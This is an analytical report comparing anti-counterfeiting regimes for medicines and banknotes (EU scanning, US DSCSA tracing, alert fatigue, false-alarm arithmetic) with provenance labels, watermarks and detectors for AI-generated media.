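# What anti-counterfeiting systems for medicines, cigarettes and banknotes suggest about labelling and detecting AI-generated media

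## What is being compared?

Anti-counterfeiting systems are the marks, codes and records that let people check whether an object is what it appears to be. Central banks build them into banknotes, drug makers print them on medicine packs, and many governments require them on cigarettes. In recent years, software that generates realistic images, sound and video has created a similar problem for media, and companies and legislators have turned to similar tools, including visible labels, hidden signals and cryptographically signed records. The older systems are useful to compare because they have a measured track record, which the newer ones mostly lack. But checking whether something is real can mean several different tasks, and different older systems are relevant to different ones.

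### Three checks

A pharmacist in Lisbon picks up a box of prescription tablets, checks that the seal is unbroken, and scans a small square barcode. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2016/161* (2016) requires that barcode to hold a product code, a batch number, an expiry date and a serial number of up to twenty characters. The product code and serial number together identify that one box. The pharmacy's software sends them to a shared database. If the database holds an active entry with the same code and serial number, the box passes, and the pharmacist marks it as used, a step known as decommissioning. Scanning a second box with the same code and serial number will then raise an alert, and the pharmacist must not hand that box over and must inform the authorities.

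Manufacturers generate the serial numbers at random, and the chance of guessing a valid one must be below one in ten thousand, so a forger does better to copy a number from a real box. The copy passes if it reaches a pharmacy counter before the original does, and the alert goes off later, for the patient with the real box.

Serialization means giving each pack its own number. Track and trace also records each time a numbered item changes hands, so that an inspector can follow its path forward or backward. The EU serializes its medicines but does not trace them in this sense. According to the European Commission's *Trends in the falsification of medicinal products* (2024), some manufacturers would like to turn the EU database into a tracing system, but it was not designed to show where packs are and does not do so.

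A shopper can check a €20 note without a database, using the steps on a small European Central Bank card, the *3-Step Security Check*. The left and right edges of the note have raised print. A watermark shows a portrait of Europa and the value when the note is held against the light. When the shopper tilts the note, the hologram shows the portrait and value again, and a band of light moves up and down the emerald-coloured number. Cash dispensers can detect other features that people need special equipment to see, according to *How well do you know your euro banknotes?*, a guide from Spain's central bank, Banco de España. Using several independent features in one item for different checkers, including the public, machines and the issuer's laboratory, is called layered security.

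When someone uploads a photograph to a social network, the network's software may look in the file for a signed record of its provenance, meaning its origin and history. The main standard for these records comes from an industry body, the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), and users see them under the name Content Credentials. A record can state who made the file, when and where it was made, which tools changed it and whether AI was used. The software checks that the signer is on a list of trusted signers and that nobody has altered the file since it was signed. It can then show the user a badge.

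If the file has no record, there is nothing to check. C2PA says "Maybe" when asked whether people should distrust such files, because adding a record is optional. Pharmacists have a much firmer legal rule for a prescription box whose code fails.

### Three strategies

Those two answers differ because the systems use different strategies. An issuer can mark genuine items, the maker of synthetic items can mark them, or a checker can inspect unmarked items for signs that they are fake.

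| Strategy | Examples | What a faker has to do | What a missing mark suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marking the genuine | Medicine codes, cigarette tracing codes, banknote features, cameras that sign their photographs | Forge or copy the mark | A fake, provided that nearly all genuine items carry the mark |
| Marking the artificial | Labels and hidden signals in AI output | Remove the mark, or use a tool that adds none | Very little |
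| Inspecting unmarked items | AI detectors, laboratory analysis of a suspect tablet | Leave no telltale traces | Nothing, since the method expects no mark |

The third column matters most for the comparison. A banknote forger has to make something difficult, whereas someone passing off an AI image as a photograph has to remove a label, which is usually easier. California's AI Transparency Act addresses this by requiring AI providers' labels to be "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove", as far as that is technically feasible. Young, Vaughan and colleagues at Microsoft (2026) judged in *Media Integrity and Authentication* that the available methods cannot meet that standard.

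Most AI labelling rules nevertheless mark artificial media rather than genuine media. According to the survey of legislation by Young and colleagues, the EU's AI Act requires providers of generative systems to make their output machine-readable and detectable as AI-made, China requires providers to attach symbols to AI-generated or AI-edited content, and South Korea requires them to tell users that a realistic image or voice came from an AI system. California's rules cover both kinds of media. AI providers there must put a hidden disclosure in what their systems generate. From January 2027, large platforms must look for standard provenance data in the files they distribute and show users what they find. From January 2028, makers of cameras and recorders must give buyers the option of embedding such data in what they capture. This last requirement marks genuine media and is the closest equivalent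 in AI law to the medicine code. Google's Pixel 10 phone and certain Leica, Nikon and Canon cameras already have C2PA signing.

The same technology can serve either strategy. A C2PA record may state that a camera took a picture or that a model generated it, so readers can infer little about a rule's purpose from the name of the tool. Inconsistent use of the word "watermarking" adds to the confusion. Fábrega, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2026), in *AI Watermarking*, read 43 bills and laws from the United States and the EU, seven of them enacted, and six other policy documents. They found that the word sometimes meant invisible signals alone, sometimes visible and invisible ones together, and sometimes every method of tracking content. The narrow sense is the useful one, in which a watermark is a signal hidden in the pixels, sound or text itself that a matching tool can read.

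Two kinds of tool also need separating. A mark reader looks for a watermark or a signed record, and it can recognise only content that someone marked. A detector judges from statistical traces whether unmarked content came from an AI system. The IPTC, a standards body for the news media, points out that software for reading C2PA records performs no AI check of any kind on the content. A result of "nothing found" from a mark reader is therefore no verdict, though it is easy to take it for one. (Fingerprinting, a further method, compares a short code computed from a file with a database of known files. It adds no mark, and it helps only with content that someone has already put on the list.)

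The aims also differ, because medicine regulators target deception, while labels on AI-generated media record how something was made. The European Medicines Agency's *Falsified medicines* defines falsified medicines as fakes presented as authorised ones. It distinguishes them from counterfeits in the legal sense, which infringe trademarks or other intellectual property. Whether a picture is a fake likewise depends on what someone claims about it. An AI-generated picture captioned as an illustration deceives nobody, while a real photograph with a false date can deceive many people.

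### What a signature proves

Signed records use digital signatures. Software runs the file through a hash function, which turns any file into a short string of characters, and even a tiny change to the file gives a different string. The signer's device puts this string into the record and signs the record with a private key, a secret number that only the signer should hold. Anyone can then use the matching public key to confirm that the private key produced the signature, and can hash the file again to confirm that the result is the same as the string in the record. NIST's *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)*, the US standard for the technique, describes digital signatures as a way to detect unauthorised changes to data and authenticate the signer.

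None of those functions establishes whether content is true. A valid record shows that a particular key signed the content and that the bits have not changed since. If a person points a signing camera at a screen showing an AI-generated image, the camera will produce a valid record of a photograph. C2PA states that provenance information alone cannot establish whether content is accurate, and Young and colleagues make trust in the content depend on trust in the signer. The signature also identifies only the key, not the person who used it. Unmitigated Risk's *Challenges in Digital Content Authentication and the Persistent Battle Against Fakes*, a post on a security blog, argues that a foreign government trying to influence an election might well find it worthwhile to extract a key from a genuine camera and sign AI images with it.

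### The arithmetic of false alarms

Any check will wrongly flag some genuine items, and the share of genuine items it flags is its false alarm rate. How likely a flagged item is to be fake depends on this rate and on the base rate, which people tend to forget. The base rate is the share of all checked items that are fake.

Take 1,000,000 items of which 1% are fake. A check catches 90% of the fakes and wrongly flags 1% of the genuine items. It catches 9,000 of the 10,000 fakes. It also flags 9,900 of the 990,000 genuine items. Of 18,900 flags, 9,000 are right, or 48%. In general, with base rate *b*, catch rate *c* and false alarm rate *f*:

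share of flags that are right = *bc* / (*bc* + (1 − *b*)*f*)

At this base rate and catch rate, a flag is more likely right than wrong only if the false alarm rate stays below about 0.9%. Cutting the false alarm rate to 0.1% makes 90% of flags right. With a false alarm rate of 1%, raising the catch rate from 90% to 100% only increases the share of correct flags from 48% to 50%.

When fakes are very rare, false alerts can far outnumber real ones even if few scans trigger an alert. The European Commission reports that the operators of the EU's medicine database aim for alerts on fewer than 0.05% of scans, and that the main causes of alerts are wrongly uploaded data, scanner problems and packs that someone has decommissioned twice. Suppose, for illustration, that one pack in a million is fake and the system catches every one. At an alert rate of 0.05%, there would be about 500 false alerts for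 each real one.

The same formula gives the probability that an item without a mark is fake, if the false alarm rate is taken as the share of genuine items that lack the mark. Suppose again that 1% of a million items are fake, and that no fake carries the mark. If 99.9% of genuine items carry it, 91% of unmarked items are fake. If only 10% of genuine items carry it, 1.1% of unmarked items are fake, barely more than the 1% among all items. Unmitigated Risk makes the same point about photography, arguing that an unsigned photograph proves nothing as long as some people use cameras that cannot sign, such as antique Leicas. The assumption that no fake carries the mark is generous, as the copied medicine number shows.

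### Four yardsticks

This report compares these systems on four measures, beginning with adoption and coverage. Adoption is the share of manufacturers, pharmacies, AI companies or platforms that use a system at all. Coverage is the share of all relevant items that are checked and still carry their mark at that point, and it can be much lower than adoption. If camera makers and AI firms mark 90% of new images, half of the marks survive uploading, and platforms check one in five of the images that still have them, adoption looks excellent but coverage is 9%.

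Adaptation is how fakers respond. They may copy the mark, steal a key, corrupt an insider, or move their fakes from a protected channel to an unprotected one, which is called displacement. Enforcement covers whether anyone checks that firms comply, and what happens when they do not or when a check finds a fake.

The evidence on all four is weaker than the precision of the published figures suggests, mainly because authorities can count only the fakes that somebody detects. The ECB's *Number of counterfeit euro banknotes remains low in 2025* (2026) gives a total of 444,000 counterfeits withdrawn from circulation that year, 20% fewer than the year before. Neither total includes forged notes that nobody noticed. The problem is worse for goods. Kim Gianopoulos, a director at GAO, the US Congress's audit agency, told an interviewer that no good measure of the trade in counterfeit goods exists,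 and that border agencies use seizures as a proxy. Seizures can rise because smugglers send more fakes or because customs officers open more parcels.

Displacement is especially hard to show. According to the European Commission, most of the falsified medicines that authorities detect in the EU are found outside the legal supply chain, often on unauthorised websites. We would expect this pattern whether scanning had pushed the fakes out of pharmacies or they had been on those websites all along.

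A control group would help to distinguish these explanations, but few regimes have one. The EU's medicine rules began to apply in nearly all member states on the same day, 9 February 2019. Greece and Italy had until February 2025 because they already ran national systems, so they cannot serve as a control group without checks. The remaining option is to compare falsification before and after the rules, but the European Commission concedes that neither the European Medicines Agency nor the national authorities had monitored cases consistently beforehand.

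## Did scanning medicine packs keep fakes out of European pharmacies?

Few falsified medicines turn up in European pharmacies, and since 2019 pharmacists in most of the EU have had to scan nearly every prescription pack before dispensing it. Scanning has caught some fakes and probably deterred others. But the European Commission, which wrote the detailed rules, concluded in July 2024 that it could not yet measure their effect, in part because pharmacists were not marking about a quarter of packs as dispensed in the database. The pharmacists' reasons are relevant to any system that relies on busy people to run a check.

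### From the factory to the counter

The legal basis for scanning packs is Directive 2011/62/EU, the Falsified Medicines Directive, which the European Parliament and the Council adopted in June 2011 after authorities detected a growing number of fakes. The European Medicines Agency describes four parts, one requiring safety features on packs and the others dealing with wholesalers, imported ingredients and a logo for legal online pharmacies. The safety features took by far the longest because they needed a second, more detailed regulation and a continent-wide database. Pharmacists began scanning on 9 February 2019, nearly eight years after the directive.

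Each pack carries a unique identifier, the square barcode with a serial number, and an anti-tampering device, such as a seal, which shows whether anyone has opened the box. The pack needs both because a valid code proves little if someone has replaced the tablets inside. The regulation specifies the code in detail but sets no design for the seal, and the European Commission found that this vagueness can make the seal less effective. The rules cover prescription medicines and a few non-prescription ones at high risk of falsification.

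A pack then passes through these steps:

1. The manufacturer prints the code, seals the box and uploads the code's contents before releasing the batch for sale, according to the paper *Medicine Shortages*.
2. The data go through a European hub to the national database, or repository, of each country where the manufacturer will sell the pack.
3. Wholesalers scan packs that reach them by an indirect route. They need not scan packs that come straight from the manufacturer, the licence holder or a wholesaler that the licence holder has designated.
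4. Parallel traders, who buy medicines in one EU country to resell in another, decommission the original codes and then print and upload new ones.
5. The pharmacist checks the seal, then scans the code to verify and decommission the pack.

The last step combines two operations, verification and decommissioning. *Falsified Medicines Directive in a Secondary Care Environment* explains that anyone with access can verify a pack repeatedly, which only queries the database, whereas decommissioning happens once and changes the pack's status. The database can detect a copied number only because of that change.

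Many packs therefore go from the factory to the pharmacy without a compulsory scan. The EU chose this design to spare wholesalers from scanning every pack, so protection depends almost entirely on the pharmacist's scan.

### Connected pharmacies and unscanned packs

Connecting nearly all pharmacies to the system took about five years. Seven months after the start, an estimated 40% of manufacturers and 25% of pharmacies, hospitals, wholesalers and other users had not joined, according to *Track & Trace*, a notice on a website for drug manufacturers. The figure for manufacturers may overstate the problem, since some make a product less than once a year. At the end of 2022, 3,967 pharmacies were still unconnected. By early 2024 the number had fallen to 6 out of about 116,000, but 760 of some 7,200 hospitals and similar institutions were still unconnected.

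The European Commission's evaluation reported that almost all pharmacies were connected to the system, but that 26% of medicines with safety features were never decommissioned, in breach of EU law, according to data from September 2023. The number of connected pharmacies alone would have made the system look almost fully used. Similarly, a list of companies that have joined C2PA does not show how often anyone reads the records.

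Leaving 26% of packs unscanned weakens the system by more than 26%. Suppose that a forger copies the number of one genuine pack onto one fake, and that pharmacists scan and decommission each pack with probability *d*, independently. The database can raise an alarm only if pharmacists scan both packs, which has probability *d*², or 55% when *d* is 74%. If the two packs are equally likely to reach a counter first, half of those alarms go off over the genuine pack, after the fake has been dispensed. Scanning would then stop about 27% of such fakes at the counter, and would stop only half even if pharmacists scanned every pack.

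These figures are illustrative, and a real forger could do better or worse. A forger who printed one number on a thousand boxes would set off an alarm when the second box was scanned, but one who could steer fakes to pharmacies that seldom scan would face very little risk.

### Why pharmacists skipped the scan

Some pharmacists admitted to the practice and blamed the number of alerts. Scanning produced many warnings they suspected were false, and each one delayed their work and annoyed the patient at the counter. The 0.05% target for the alert rate comes from the European Medicines Verification Organisation (EMVO), the industry body that runs the European hub. In March 2024 seven countries, counting Northern Ireland separately, had alert rates between 0.16% and 1.17%. The highest rate was in Liechtenstein, which has few pharmacies.

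Even 1.17% sounds low, so the table shows how many alerts several such rates would produce in a pharmacy with about 3,000 transactions a week. That figure is a rough estimate for Germany, where the system handled 50 million transactions a week in 2025 and 16,601 public pharmacies were using it, according to ABDA's *securPharm* (2026), a fact sheet from the German pharmacists' federation. Dividing the transactions among those pharmacies gives too high a number, since hospitals and wholesalers also use the system, but it gives a sense of scale. The rate for the whole system comes from Queirós, in *EMVO and EMVS Update*, a set of slides from EMVO.

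| Alert rate | Alerts per million scans | Alerts a week at 3,000 scans |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05% (target) | 500 | 1 or 2 |
| 0.08% (whole system, December 2025) | 800 | 2 or 3 |
| 0.16% (lowest of the seven countries) | 1,600 | 5 |
| 1.17% (Liechtenstein) | 11,700 | 35 |

A pharmacist can investigate one or two alerts a week. With 35 a week, or about six every working day, the pharmacist would be tempted to stop checking them, particularly if none had ever turned out to be a fake.

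Almost none of the alerts involve a falsified medicine. The European Medicines Agency recorded 11 confirmed cases of falsification from 2019 until the evaluation, counting only medicines that the EU authorises centrally and not those that national authorities approve. Queirós gives about 14 billion transactions a year, so an alert rate of 0.08% means roughly 11 million alerts. A case may involve many packs, but if each of the 11 cases had involved 1,000 packs, and every pack had set off an alert, there would have been 11,000 real alerts in about five years. That is one for every thousand alerts the system now produces in a year.

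When people stop responding to an alarm because it is nearly always false, this is usually called alert fatigue. The pharmacists had reason to behave this way, because most alerts had technical or clerical causes and the pharmacist had to deal with the delay no matter who had made the mistake.

Pharmacists also complained about the scanning itself. *The impact of global falsified medicines regulation on healthcare stakeholders* (Melia, English and Naughton, 2024) reviewed 13 studies, 11 of them from Europe. In one survey, community pharmacists reported that scanning interrupted their work, left less time for patients and distracted them from clinical checks, which could cause errors. The scanner's position in the dispensary also got in the way. One pharmacist called the process a "huge amount of work for no real benefit", and others thought manufacturers should do the verifying. Yet in another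 survey 77.5% of respondents believed the system might improve patient safety, so many who disliked the procedure may still have supported its purpose.

Hospitals had a different problem because of the volume of packs they handle. A community pharmacist already picks up each box, but a hospital may receive hundreds of identical ones and have to scan them individually. In 2018 national experts proposed a single code for a whole shipment, so that a hospital could decommission its contents together. The EAHP, the European association of hospital pharmacists, still listed funding among its members' main concerns. Hospitals also have only ten days to reverse a decommissioning. After that, a hospital can use the pack only on its own premises, which makes it harder to lend stock to another hospital.

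Hospital studies disagree about how much scanning disrupts work. Melia and colleagues cite one that found little effect on staff's daily work, along with an estimate that decommissioning a pack takes 250 to 300 milliseconds. A Polish study from the same year found that scanning did impede daily work. Preparation may explain the difference, as an Austrian study in the review suggests. Less than a third of a second per pack cannot explain much of the resentment. Fetching packs to a scanner and sorting out what to do when it rejects one probably take far longer.

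### Letting suspicious packs through

The rules forbid pharmacists from dispensing a pack that fails the check. Applying them strictly in 2019 would have denied patients many good medicines, so EMVO promoted a "stabilisation period" during which pharmacists could inspect a pack that had raised an alert and dispense it if the packaging looked sound. Countries extended the period several times, and six member states still allowed it in March 2024.

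The exemption kept medicines available, but it also removed much of the point of scanning. A pharmacist who can override any alert after looking at the box is relying on the same visual judgement as before 2019, and a good forger can make a convincing box. The exemption probably also taught pharmacists that alerts did not matter, although nobody seems to have tested that.

Austria phased in its scanning rules over seven years, according to *Safety features AMVS* by its medicines regulator, BASG. Scanning began in February 2019 with a year of stabilisation, in which pharmacists decided for themselves what to do with packs that raised a message. A six-year "start phase" followed, during which errors fell. The rate of level-5 messages, which signal a possible fake, was between 0.0% and 0.1% in June 2024 and between 0.00% and 0.01% by November 2025. Austria applied the rules in full only after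 this, on 9 February 2026. Pharmacists there may now dispense a pack that has raised an alarm only after someone has cleared up the cause.

Austria took seven years to make its alarm binding, even though it has only about 1,400 public pharmacies and its regulator describes it as Europe's leader in connecting users. Reducing errors before enforcing the alarm strictly seems sensible. Strict enforcement at a high error rate would have blocked genuine medicines every day and given pharmacists good reason to avoid the scanner. When at most one scan in ten thousand triggers a message, a pharmacy has time to stop and ask. But for years the scan offered less protection than the law promised.

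### Who runs the database

The regulation left the running of the EU's system to the companies and professions in the supply chain, not governments, and they set up non-profit organisations to do it. Associations of research-based drug makers, generics makers, parallel traders, wholesalers and community pharmacists founded EMVO. Each country has a similar organisation for its national repository, except that Belgium and Luxembourg share one. In Italy, for example, eight trade associations sit on the board. The companies that hold the medicines' marketing licences pay the costs.

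The arrangement cost governments little, gave pharmacists and wholesalers a say in a system they have to use every day, and reassured companies about their data, since scans show who sells how much of what. Matilde Sánchez Reyes, who leads Spain's federation of wholesalers and is a vice-president of the Spanish verification body, said the repository had needed a high level of trust from the start because it holds such sensitive information, according to Europa Press' *El SEVeM destaca su papel en la seguridad de los medicamentos* (2026).

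The same sensitivity caused other problems. The European Commission reported internal conflicts over the use of the information, and found that differences between the associations on the boards could prevent strategic decisions. Their contracts with software suppliers did not guarantee quick changes, which delayed the IT tools. Because each country stores its own data, national authorities could not in practice immediately trace a pack's history across borders, although the regulation entitles them to that record. A public agency might have had some of these problems too, but conflicts over data seem less likely there because it would not be made up of competitors.

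A body like EMVO also cannot punish the businesses that belong to its member organisations. It can count the pharmacies that fail to decommission packs, but only national authorities can inspect or fine them. *Track & Trace* reported that the stakeholders themselves called for inspections in 2019. Five years later the European Commission was still urging authorities to put enough resources into supervision.

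Tying payment to scanning may work better than inspections, because a pharmacy that cannot claim payment without a scan is unlikely to forget it. Four of the 19 national authorities that answered a survey for the evaluation already used the repositories for reimbursement. A Spanish decree of 2026 will let pharmacies use the pack's identifier to create a digital coupon when they bill the public health service, replacing the paper one cut from the box. Spain's alert rate was already below 0.05%, lower than those of France and Germany, though this comparison comes from the Spanish verification body at its own anniversary event.

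### Greece, Italy and the figures since 2024

Greece, one of the two countries with a later deadline, had used an authenticity strip on medicine packs since 1987, according to its medicines regulator, which reports excellent results (EOF, 2025). The EU safety features have applied there since 9 February 2025, and the country has since connected fully to the European verification system, according to a notice from the Finnish verification body (Fimvo, *Greece is fully connected to the EMVS*).

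Italy's entry in 2025 was mostly legal, as its national repository connected to the European hub only in 2026. The Italian decree came into force on 8 February 2025 and requires the barcode and seal, but manufacturers may use the old pharmaceutical sticker instead for two years (Baker McKenzie, *Italy*, 2025). Penalties are milder during this transition (Osborne Clarke, *Life Sciences and Healthcare*). Marcello Matarrelli, who runs the Italian verification body, told Buonamico (*Il sistema è pronto. Ora tocca alla filiera*, 2026) that a pilot had found no structural problems with logistics, but that some scanners could not read the new codes correctly. Some of these needed new settings or software, and a few might need replacing. Depots and wholesalers were still signing up in summer 2026, aiming to finish by the end of the year. From 9 February 2027 the requirement will cover both prescription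 and non-prescription medicines (Mezentseva and Fuentes Maestro, *Italy's transition to EU serialization*).

Italy has also kept a security label from the state printing works alongside the EU features. An agency text on the website PalermoMania misread the 26% figure in defending this choice, arguing that the EU system fails to trace a quarter of medicines and that adopting it unchanged would have put about €7 billion of spending beyond the treasury's control. The missing 26% were packs that nobody had checked out when dispensing them, and an extra label does not make anyone scan a pack.

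That gap has since narrowed. Queirós puts decommissioning at 90.01% in December 2025, up 18% since January 2023, and the alert rate at 0.08%, down 56% over the same period. This implies an earlier alert rate of about 0.18%. More than 145,000 pharmacies, hospitals and other users are connected. Scanning rose as false alerts became rarer, which fits the pharmacists' explanation. But the Commission also put more pressure on national governments in those years, and the totals do not show how much each contributed to the rise in scanning.

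Under the earlier assumptions, raising *d* from 74% to 90% increases the chance that a copied number triggers an alarm from 55% to 81%. The alert rate remains above its target, and one pack in ten still reaches a patient without the legally required step.

### Fewer fakes, or few to begin with?

In its evaluation, the European Commission credited the measures with keeping fakes out of pharmacies, so that they "stay in the illegal circuit", and with giving investigators useful data. That is hard to reconcile with its other finding, that a complete and firm assessment of the measures' impact was impossible.

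The way the system works supports the first conclusion. A forger who wants to sell through pharmacies now needs valid serial numbers as well as a good box, and cannot reuse the numbers freely. All 19 authorities in the survey use the repositories in investigations. The system also had a clear success in 2023, when falsified packs of the diabetes drug Ozempic appeared in Germany. The drug was in short supply because of demand for it as a weight-loss treatment. Melia and colleagues recount that scans showed the packs' serial numbers were inactive, and that investigators traced the packs to Austrian and German wholesalers. The system exists to catch fakes like these, which had already got past wholesalers.

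Every national authority that replied to the survey thought the supply chain in its area had been safe before the EU rules, and wholesalers and pharmacists agreed. These groups knew the supply chain best, but they were not neutral. The authorities were assessing their own earlier work, and pharmacists who disliked scanning had a reason to call it unnecessary. Still, if these groups were even roughly right, there were few fakes for the system to remove, and its benefit would be small however well it worked. Melia and colleagues found that the rules did not yet appear to meet their main aim categorically, but credited the rules with strengthening the supply chain. Most of the 13 studies they reviewed dealt with costs and workflow, which is no basis for estimating how many fakes the rules kept out.

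Case counts don't show whether scanning worked either. The European Medicines Agency recorded 30 potential cases between 2011 and 2016 and 11 confirmed ones since 2019. These figures aren't comparable, because "potential" and "confirmed" are different categories and member states use different procedures to decide which is which. More scanning could also raise the count by revealing fakes that would previously have gone unnoticed.

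The trade in fake medicines continues outside pharmacies. Pharmig's *Großeinsatz gegen gefälschte Arzneimittel* (2026), a press release from the Austrian drug industry, describes an operation in which police and other authorities in 30 countries seized fake medicines and other illegal products worth about €33 million between April and November 2025. Criminals have also stolen genuine medicines from hospitals and sold them back into the legal supply chain with false papers.

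Scanning probably made it somewhat harder for fakes to get into European pharmacies, which were already well protected. The Ozempic case is stronger evidence for this than any of the totals, but a single case can't show how often fakes get through. The European Commission expects that full use of the system and standardised reporting would let it count falsifications properly. Those counts would show the trend from then on, but no one can now count the fakes that passed through European pharmacies before 2019.

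## Why has US medicine tracing taken so long?

European pharmacists check each pack at the counter, but EU rules do not require firms to trace its path to the pharmacy. A US law of November 2013 requires firms that sell a prescription medicine to pass a record of the sale to the buyer, but does not require pharmacists to scan the pack before handing it to a patient. Thirteen years later, small pharmacies are still exempt from the electronic part of the system. Tracing has taken this long mostly because thousands of firms had to send one another accurate data about individual packs, and the regulator was unwilling to enforce a rule that would have held up genuine medicines wherever the data were wrong.

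### What the Act requires

The Drug Supply Chain Security Act (DSCSA) took effect in stages over ten years, on a schedule set out in *§ 360eee–1* of the U.S. Code. From January 2015, a seller had to give the buyer two kinds of document that still matter. The transaction information lists the product, its strength, the number of containers, the lot, the date, and the names and addresses of both firms. The transaction statement is the seller's declaration that, among other things, it did not knowingly ship a suspect product. From the same date, firms could deal only with authorised trading partners, which for a wholesaler means having a valid licence.

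The next stage put a product identifier on each pack, a barcode holding the same four items as the European one. The last stage, due in November 2023, required firms to exchange the documents electronically, in a form that one another's systems could read, and to list the identifier of every pack in the sale. A record that might previously have shown only that a wholesaler had sold 48 bottles from a certain lot would then identify each bottle.

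No central database holds a pack's whole path. Each firm keeps its own records, and when the authorities recall a medicine or suspect a fake, they ask the firms for the records of each sale back to the manufacturer. A pharmacy has to check identifiers with the manufacturer only when it suspects a product. It must then check at least three packs or 10% of the suspect stock, whichever is greater, and the manufacturer has 24 hours to reply.

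That is a much weaker check than the European one. Suppose a pharmacy has 100 suspect packs, of which five are fakes with invented serial numbers. If it checks the legal minimum of ten, it will miss all five 58% of the time. A careful pharmacist would check more, but even checking all 100 would not catch copied numbers, because the manufacturer confirms only that it issued a number, and no step marks that number as used. The American design is better for tracing where a fake came from, provided that the firms' documents are truthful, and some were not.

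The US system also needs more firms to cooperate. In the EU, a pharmacist can check a pack by scanning its number if the manufacturer has uploaded it. The American record has a gap wherever a firm in the chain sends nothing, or sends a file the next firm cannot use.

### The deadlines

The regulator, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), has postponed almost every stage that involves serial numbers.

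| Requirement | Date in the Act | Date after FDA's delays | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturers put identifiers on packs | 27 November 2017 | 27 November 2018 | 1 year |
| Electronic tracing, manufacturers | 27 November 2023 | 27 May 2025 | 1½ years |
| Electronic tracing, wholesalers | 27 November 2023 | 27 August 2025 | 1¾ years |
| Electronic tracing, large pharmacies | 27 November 2023 | 27 November 2025 | 2 years |
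| Electronic tracing, small pharmacies | 27 November 2023 | 27 November 2027 | 4 years |

The FDA announced the first delay five months before the identifier deadline, to give manufacturers more time and avoid supply disruptions (FDA, 2017). It gave the same two reasons for nearly every later delay. In August 2023, three months before electronic tracing was due, it gave the whole industry a one-year "stabilisation period" (FDA, *DSCSA compliance policies establish 1-year stabilization period for implementing electronic systems*, 2023).

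By the spring of 2024 officials were insisting that there would be no more delays. In June they exempted small pharmacies until November 2026, and in October an FDA letter postponed the deadline for other firms. The letter was stricter than the earlier delay, since it covered only firms that had already set up data connections with their trading partners or could document that they had tried. It also staggered the new deadlines, starting with manufacturers, whose data the other firms need.

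On 6 August 2026 FDA extended the small-pharmacy exemption by another year, according to *A Refill on Relief* (2026), a client note from the law firm ArentFox Schiff. This time much of the fault was the agency's. The Act required an independent assessment, by May 2022, of whether pharmacies with 25 or fewer full-time employees could manage electronic tracing. FDA did not open the survey for that assessment until August 2026, more than four years after the deadline. FDA's *Exemptions under the Drug Supply Chain Security Act* gives the need to finish the assessment as the reason for the extension.

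### Waiting for the firm upstream

The Act did not name a data format. Most firms settled on EPCIS, a standard for recording what happens to numbered items, but many manufacturers were slow to send data in it. RAPS's *Pharmaceutical trading partners lagging in exchanging electronic product information* reported that 59% of manufacturers in a 2020 survey by the wholesalers' trade group, the Healthcare Distribution Alliance (HDA), were not sending such data to wholesalers, so at most 41% were. By October 2022, a year before the deadline, 32% were sending at least some, according to Pharmaceutical Commerce's *HDA Annual DSCSA Readiness Survey Shows Progress but Gaps Remain* (2022), although 62% of wholesalers could already receive and process it. The 2020 survey went to only 52 manufacturers, and the mix of respondents may have changed, so the fall could be noise, but there is no sign of a rush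 to be ready.

Data exchange was still poor midway through the stabilisation year. In July 2024 the chain pharmacies' association, NACDS, told FDA that only 25% to 50% of manufacturers were sending accurate and complete data, according to *HDA, NACDS call on FDA to grant DSCSA reprieve* (Eglovitch, 2024). *What does FDA's Small Dispenser Exemption really mean?* (2024), from the association of state pharmacy boards, NABP, reported that large pharmacies and health systems were receiving less than half the files they expected, and some only 20% to 30%.

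Companies at each stage of the supply chain had a reason to wait for those before them. NCPA (2024), the association of independent pharmacies, told FDA that its members were getting incomplete data from wholesalers, who were getting incomplete data from manufacturers. Many pharmacies were therefore putting off deciding whether to buy a compliance system. This seems reasonable, since they could not test software on files that never arrived. But it meant that pharmacies began preparing only when manufacturers had finished, and a single deadline for everyone did not allow for that.

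The delays may have encouraged more delay. In 2021 HDA complained that FDA's leniency had let some firms think they could "take their foot off the gas" (RAPS, 2021). But in 2025 HDA's head credited FDA's extra time for the industry's success. Wholesalers and manufacturers had mostly met their 2025 deadlines, and in a June 2025 survey of HDA members the median rate of accurate data exchange for individual items was 98.5%, according to *Most distributors met DSCSA requirements by August deadline* (Eglovitch, 2025).

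Both claims could be true. An open-ended reprieve rewards firms that have done nothing, whereas the October 2024 exemption was available only to firms that had started. It is hard to say more, because the 2025 dates were also the first that firms had strong reason to believe would hold.

Even at 98.5% accuracy, 15 packs in a delivery of 1,000 have something wrong with their data, and half of the surveyed relationships may do worse. At an FDA meeting that September, pharmacies were still complaining of incomplete or inaccurate data and slow replies to requests for corrections, according to Hogan Lovells' *DSCSA supply chain rules in 2026, and how upstream partners can de-risk*. Some of their contracts with suppliers did not name a person to contact.

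### When the record is wrong and the medicine is real

A missing file can block a sale because the law bars wholesalers from accepting a medicine unless the seller provides the documents. Once those documents must list every serial number, a clerical mistake can make a good pack unsellable. Trading partners told FDA in 2024 that they could not resolve missing or wrong data without significantly delaying deliveries, including those of medicines already in shortage. NACDS warned of "catastrophic failures in the supply chain". The association had an interest in saying so, but the warning was credible because at best half of manufacturers were sending usable data.

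European regulators had the same problem and let pharmacists override the alarm, while the FDA postponed the requirement. In both cases patients got their medicines, but the check did little for several years.

### The smallest firms

About 95% of the 19,400 independent pharmacies that NCPA represents have 25 or fewer full-time staff (NCPA, 2024), which would be about 18,400 pharmacies. This group overlaps imperfectly with the exempt pharmacies because FDA counts only pharmacists and qualified technicians, and counts them across the whole company that owns the pharmacy. A shop with many cashiers can therefore qualify, while a small branch of a big chain cannot.

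Cost estimates are poor. The most striking one, up to $110,000 per pharmacy, comes from a study that the consultancy Accenture prepared for pharmacy trade groups, described in RFID Journal's *Drug Pedigree Mandate Could Be Expensive* (2008). The study concerned an earlier bill and included radio tags as well as barcodes, so it is a poor guide to what the present law costs. The pharmacists' professional association, APhA (2024), reported a more relevant but small survey from early 2024, with 81 respondents, mostly from independent pharmacies. Of those who dispense medicines, 14% had fully implemented the system. Over half of the independents named cost, time and understanding the requirements as significant challenges.

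FDA's own assessment should be better, though perhaps not by much. FDA planned to invite 18,430 companies and expected 922 to complete the questionnaire, according to its *Small Dispensers Assessment Under the Drug Supply Chain Security Act* (2025). Just over 500 responded, or about 3% of the planned invitations, according to NCPA's *Pharmacies speak up on DSCSA* (2026). Pharmacies that find tracing hardest may have been the most likely to respond, or the least likely to have two hours for the questionnaire. FDA does not intend to calculate margins of error.

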